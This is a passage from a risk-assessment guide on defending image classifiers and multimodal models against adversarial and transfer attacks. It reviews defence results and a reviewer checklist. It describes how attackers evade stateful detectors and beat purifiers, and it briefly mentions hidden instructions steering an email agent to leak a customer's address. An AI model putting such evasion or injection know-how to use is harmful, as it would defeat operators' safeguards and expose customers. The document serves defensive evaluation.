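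Hiding scores takes little effort and makes it harder for attackers to tell how close they are to success. It slows query-based attacks but doesn't stop them, because some need only the label.

Detecting suspicious sequences of queries takes more work, because the operator must store a compact description of each recent query and flag any new query that is too similar to an old one. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), an early proposal of this kind, recommends using it alongside a separate defence against transfer attacks. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) also treats transfer as a separate problem, and concludes that stateful defences are not yet secure even against the query-based attacks they are meant to detect.

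Part of the difficulty is that honest users also send similar inputs. A seller may upload five nearly identical photos of one bicycle. If the marketplace sets a strict threshold, it flags that seller. If it sets a loose one, an attacker can avoid detection by making slightly larger changes between queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms. The marketplace should therefore ask a vendor for both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, measured on its own sellers' uploads.

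### Training a model against transferred attacks

Adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data, can address transfer directly. Early versions altered photos using the gradient of the model being trained. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that such a model could learn to produce misleading gradients instead of learning to resist attacks. A simple white-box test made one defended network look safer than a transfer test did. The network misclassified 26.6% of photos altered in a single step along its own gradient, but about 36% of photos altered on other networks. Adding a small random step before the step along its own gradient raised the error to 64.8%.

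The paper's remedy was to make some of the altered photos using other, already trained networks. The researchers then tested the resulting network against attacks made using networks they had kept out of its training.

| Version of one ImageNet network | Error on ordinary photos | Worst error under transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial training on its own gradients | 19.8% | 34.5% |
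| Ensemble adversarial training | 20.2% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and removed most of the extra error that the attacks caused. But those attacks were simple by today's standards, and the newer ones in Wang and colleagues' benchmark transfer much better.

#### PubDef

Sitawarin and colleagues developed the same idea for a more limited attacker, who downloads public models and runs known attack methods on them. This attacker can't train a surrogate or query the target to refine the attack. The knife seller fits this description well.

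The defender also knows which models are public and can use them to make the attacker's altered photos in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted public models into four groups: those trained normally, and those trained to withstand small changes to every pixel, changes with a limited total size, or ordinary damage such as blur. They took one model from each group, or from only three groups where few suitable models existed. They used one basic attack on each model to alter the training photos, then trained the defended model on ordinary and altered photos together.

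The test combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, which gave 264 attacks. The reported accuracy is the accuracy under the most damaging attack.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best standard adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

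Ordinary accuracy matters most to a business that faces few attacks. At the ImageNet rates, a marketplace that handles 100,000 photos a day would see 1,800 more errors a day with PubDef and 17,400 more with standard adversarial training. PubDef lowered ordinary accuracy more on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, where the drop was 5.3 points. Training with PubDef took about half as long as standard adversarial training because the defender makes the altered photos once and reuses them.

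The defended model also resisted attacks it had not trained on. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 70.6% under the attacks it had seen and 63.0% under the worst of all 264 attacks. The choice of source models mattered more than their number. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the model trained against blur and similar damage lowered accuracy under attack by 31.7 points, while increasing the number of source models from four to as many as 24 raised it by only about one point.

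PubDef depends heavily on its assumptions about the attacker. An attacker who has the model's weights can reduce its accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, an attack with 1,000 queries reduced its accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for standard adversarial training. Adding random noise to each input, which confuses attackers who compare the model's answers, raised PubDef's accuracy under attack to 79.8% but lowered its accuracy without an attack to 88.9%. Standard adversarial training with noise did almost as well, at 78.9% under attack and 85.0% without one. PubDef's advantage is therefore greatest where the operator can limit queries by other means.

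Sitawarin and colleagues also warn that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate. The gang that spent \$80,000 on surrogates to attack the bank is such an attacker, so the published figures don't apply to it.

#### Tests of strong black-box attacks on robust models

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on two copies of one network, one undefended and one with standard adversarial training. Attackers could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Eleven of the attacks fooled the undefended copy more than 40% of the time, but all 13 fooled the defended copy less than 17% of the time.

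When the limit rose to 16 steps, only three attacks had success rates above 20% against the defended copy, and all three query the target. These rates count only photos whose label changed under attack, so they support the suspicion that ordinary errors explain much of the 40% success rate that Wang and colleagues' benchmark reported for a weak attack on an adversarially trained model.

The attacker can respond by using a robust model as the surrogate. This raised one transfer attack's success rate from 0.53% to 8.16% against one of the strongest defended models, but robust surrogates lowered success by an average of 35 percentage points against an undefended network. An attacker with a single attempt therefore benefits from knowing whether the target was adversarially trained, which gives the operator a modest reason not to publicise it.

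Neither this study nor PubDef covers the multimodal models that Nie and colleagues attacked in 2026. Djilani and colleagues note that research on making such large general-purpose models robust has barely begun. The evidence for adversarial training is fairly strong for a marketplace that trains its own photo classifier. A company that sends pictures to a commercial multimodal model can't retrain it, so the company has to rely more on checks around the model.

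### Model diversity, second checks and limits on agents

Sitawarin and colleagues found that training one model against attacks from several sources worked better than switching between models, which operators sometimes hope will confuse attackers. They tested both defences against attacks generated from four public models. The single model, trained against all four sources, reached between 90.4% and 96.3% accuracy, depending on the attack. For the switching defence, they trained four models, each to resist attacks from one source, and picked one at random for each input. Even with the best possible selection probabilities, accuracy under attack was 73.0%, because the attacker still had a fair chance of meeting a model that was weak against the attack.

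Combining the outputs of several models can also protect less well than expected. Djilani and colleagues tested a system that blends a robust model with a standard one. It ranked second on a public leaderboard for white-box robustness, yet seven of the black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older models with plain adversarial training. The researchers suspect that the standard model caused this, because attackers usually prepare their inputs on standard models.

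Defences of one type can also share a weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested purifiers, which use a generative model to clean images. Each purifier withstood an ordinary attack, but an attack prepared on one of them also worked against the others. That attack did better than several attacks designed to defeat purifiers.

These results affect how much protection to expect from a second check. Suppose a classifier misses 200 of 1,000 altered photos, and the marketplace adds a second classifier that also misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 40 photos get past both. If both started from the same public network, the second might miss 80% of the photos that the first missed, so 160 would get through and the second classifier would reduce the harm by only a fifth.

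A check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, such as a seller's account history, a list of stolen documents, or a phone call to the victim. Altering a selfie changes none of these. The bank's second check could make selfie fraud unprofitable for a new gang, but that calculation assumed the check would stop four in five of the attacks that had already beaten the face model. The bank has to measure that share on such attacks, not on ordinary applications.

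For an agent, the most dependable defence is often to remove a power that its job doesn't need. If the email assistant can send messages only to people the staff member has written to before, hidden instructions can't make it send a customer's address to a stranger. This works however persuasive the instructions are, as long as ordinary software enforces the rule and the model can't change it. The rule doesn't stop an attacker who is already one of those contacts, or prevent the assistant from writing a false summary. The bank should list what the assistant can still do under the rule and keep a row in the register for the most harmful item.

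An operator shouldn't count a higher reasoning setting as a defence against altered pictures. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, and the attacks' success rate did not fall consistently as effort rose. For GPT-5.5, it was six points higher at high effort than without reasoning, though a gap of that size on one model is weak evidence that reasoning makes attacks worse. In one case, the model resisted an altered picture when it answered directly but described the attacker's chosen scene when it reasoned first. A likely explanation is that the alteration corrupts what the model perceives, so further reasoning starts from the wrong picture.

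### Retesting against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can look strong only because nobody has yet designed an attack for it. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran an older and a newer transfer attack against the same defences, using the same undefended network as the surrogate.

| Defence | Success of the older attack | Success of the newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 40.6% | 49.7% |
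| Denoiser that won a 2017 contest | 17.9% | 73.6% |
| Purification with a diffusion model | 13.3% | 41.3% |

An operator using only the first column would prefer the denoiser to adversarial training by a wide margin, but the second column reverses their order. The rates include ordinary errors, which probably inflate the figures for adversarial training most, so it may perform even better than the table shows.

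Averages can mislead in the same way. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that the winning defence in the 2017 contest classified 95.3% of altered photos correctly on average but only 11.8% under some attacks. Another entry had a lower average but classified at least 53.6% correctly under every attack submitted. If real attackers can choose their method, the worst result is a better guide than the average.

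Attackers often learn about a defence from vendors' advertising, published research or former employees. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine published defences against black-box attackers who adapted to them. On each of two datasets, seven of the nine improved accuracy by less than 25%. Some newer defences have not been tested against adaptive attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody had yet attacked the diffusion-based purifiers for text by computing gradients through the purifier, as researchers had done for images. The same gap existed for CoDefend, a defence for multimodal models.

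The tester should get a description of the defence, but not the weights, and enough time to design an attack against it. If the marketplace has installed a purifier, the tester includes a public purifier when preparing the photos. If it has used adversarial training, the tester tries robust surrogates. The success rate from this test should go in the register. The rate for an attacker who knows nothing about the defence can go beside it, and the difference between the two is an estimate of how much protection secrecy adds.

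A model needs another test after each update, even if its defence hasn't changed. Djilani and colleagues suspect that further training at a high learning rate weakened the robustness of one of their surrogate models. If they are right, fine-tuning a defended model on new photos might remove part of its protection while improving its ordinary accuracy. A new filter, base model or agent permission can also change the test result. The bank should ask for a contract clause that requires the supplier to give notice before each update, so that the bank knows when to retest.

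### What rules and guidance ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the measures must address poisoned training data and pretrained models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks. A provider has to show that its measures suit the circumstances and the risks, which is easier with a threat model and test results than with a list of products it has bought.

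*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the amending law postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

The legal categories don't follow the bank's ranking. The Act lists models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. It also leaves out biometric checks whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. So the bank's credit model may come under Article 15 while its face check does not, although the face check is near the top of the register. The bank should record the legal status of each system without using it as a measure of risk.

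The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary guidance. It gives companies and testers common names for attacks and defences, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. A supplier's claim to "follow NIST" therefore doesn't show which attacks the model withstood. The 2025 edition replaced one published in January 2024, so a reviewer should check which edition an assessment used and whether a newer one has appeared.

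### A checklist for the reviewer

A reviewer can use these questions to check a finished assessment. If the answer to one is "no", the assessment can still be useful, but the reviewer should find out how much that answer could change the ranking.

1. Does each attacker have a stated goal that anyone could check, and realistic limits on knowledge, queries and money?
2. Did the assessor ask the supplier which public model it started from, what other customers can see, and how many of them use the same model?
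3. Did the testers use the best surrogates and methods that the attacker could obtain, and did they name them?
4. Did they measure errors on unaltered inputs, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks?
5. Does every success rate come with the number of attempts, a range, the model version and the date?
6. Did the test run through the whole system, including any staff who review cases, and count only attempts that reached the goal?
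7. Does the register separate how often people attack from how often attacks work, and does it mark guesses as guesses?
8. Do harms to people appear in their own terms, with the number affected and whether anyone can undo the harm?
9. Did the assessor avoid treating a lack of public incidents as proof that attacks are rare?
10. For each defence, does the assessment name the route it closes? A limit on queries listed as protection against a prepared photo is an error.
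11. Did someone attack each defence with knowledge of how it works, and does the assessment report the worst result as well as the average?
12. If the assessment relies on two checks, did anyone measure how often the second stops attacks that have already beaten the first?
13. Does the assessment give the cost of each defence to honest users, such as wrong rejections and lost accuracy?
14. Does it name a person who must repeat the tests, and the changes to the model, the defences or an agent's permissions that require it?
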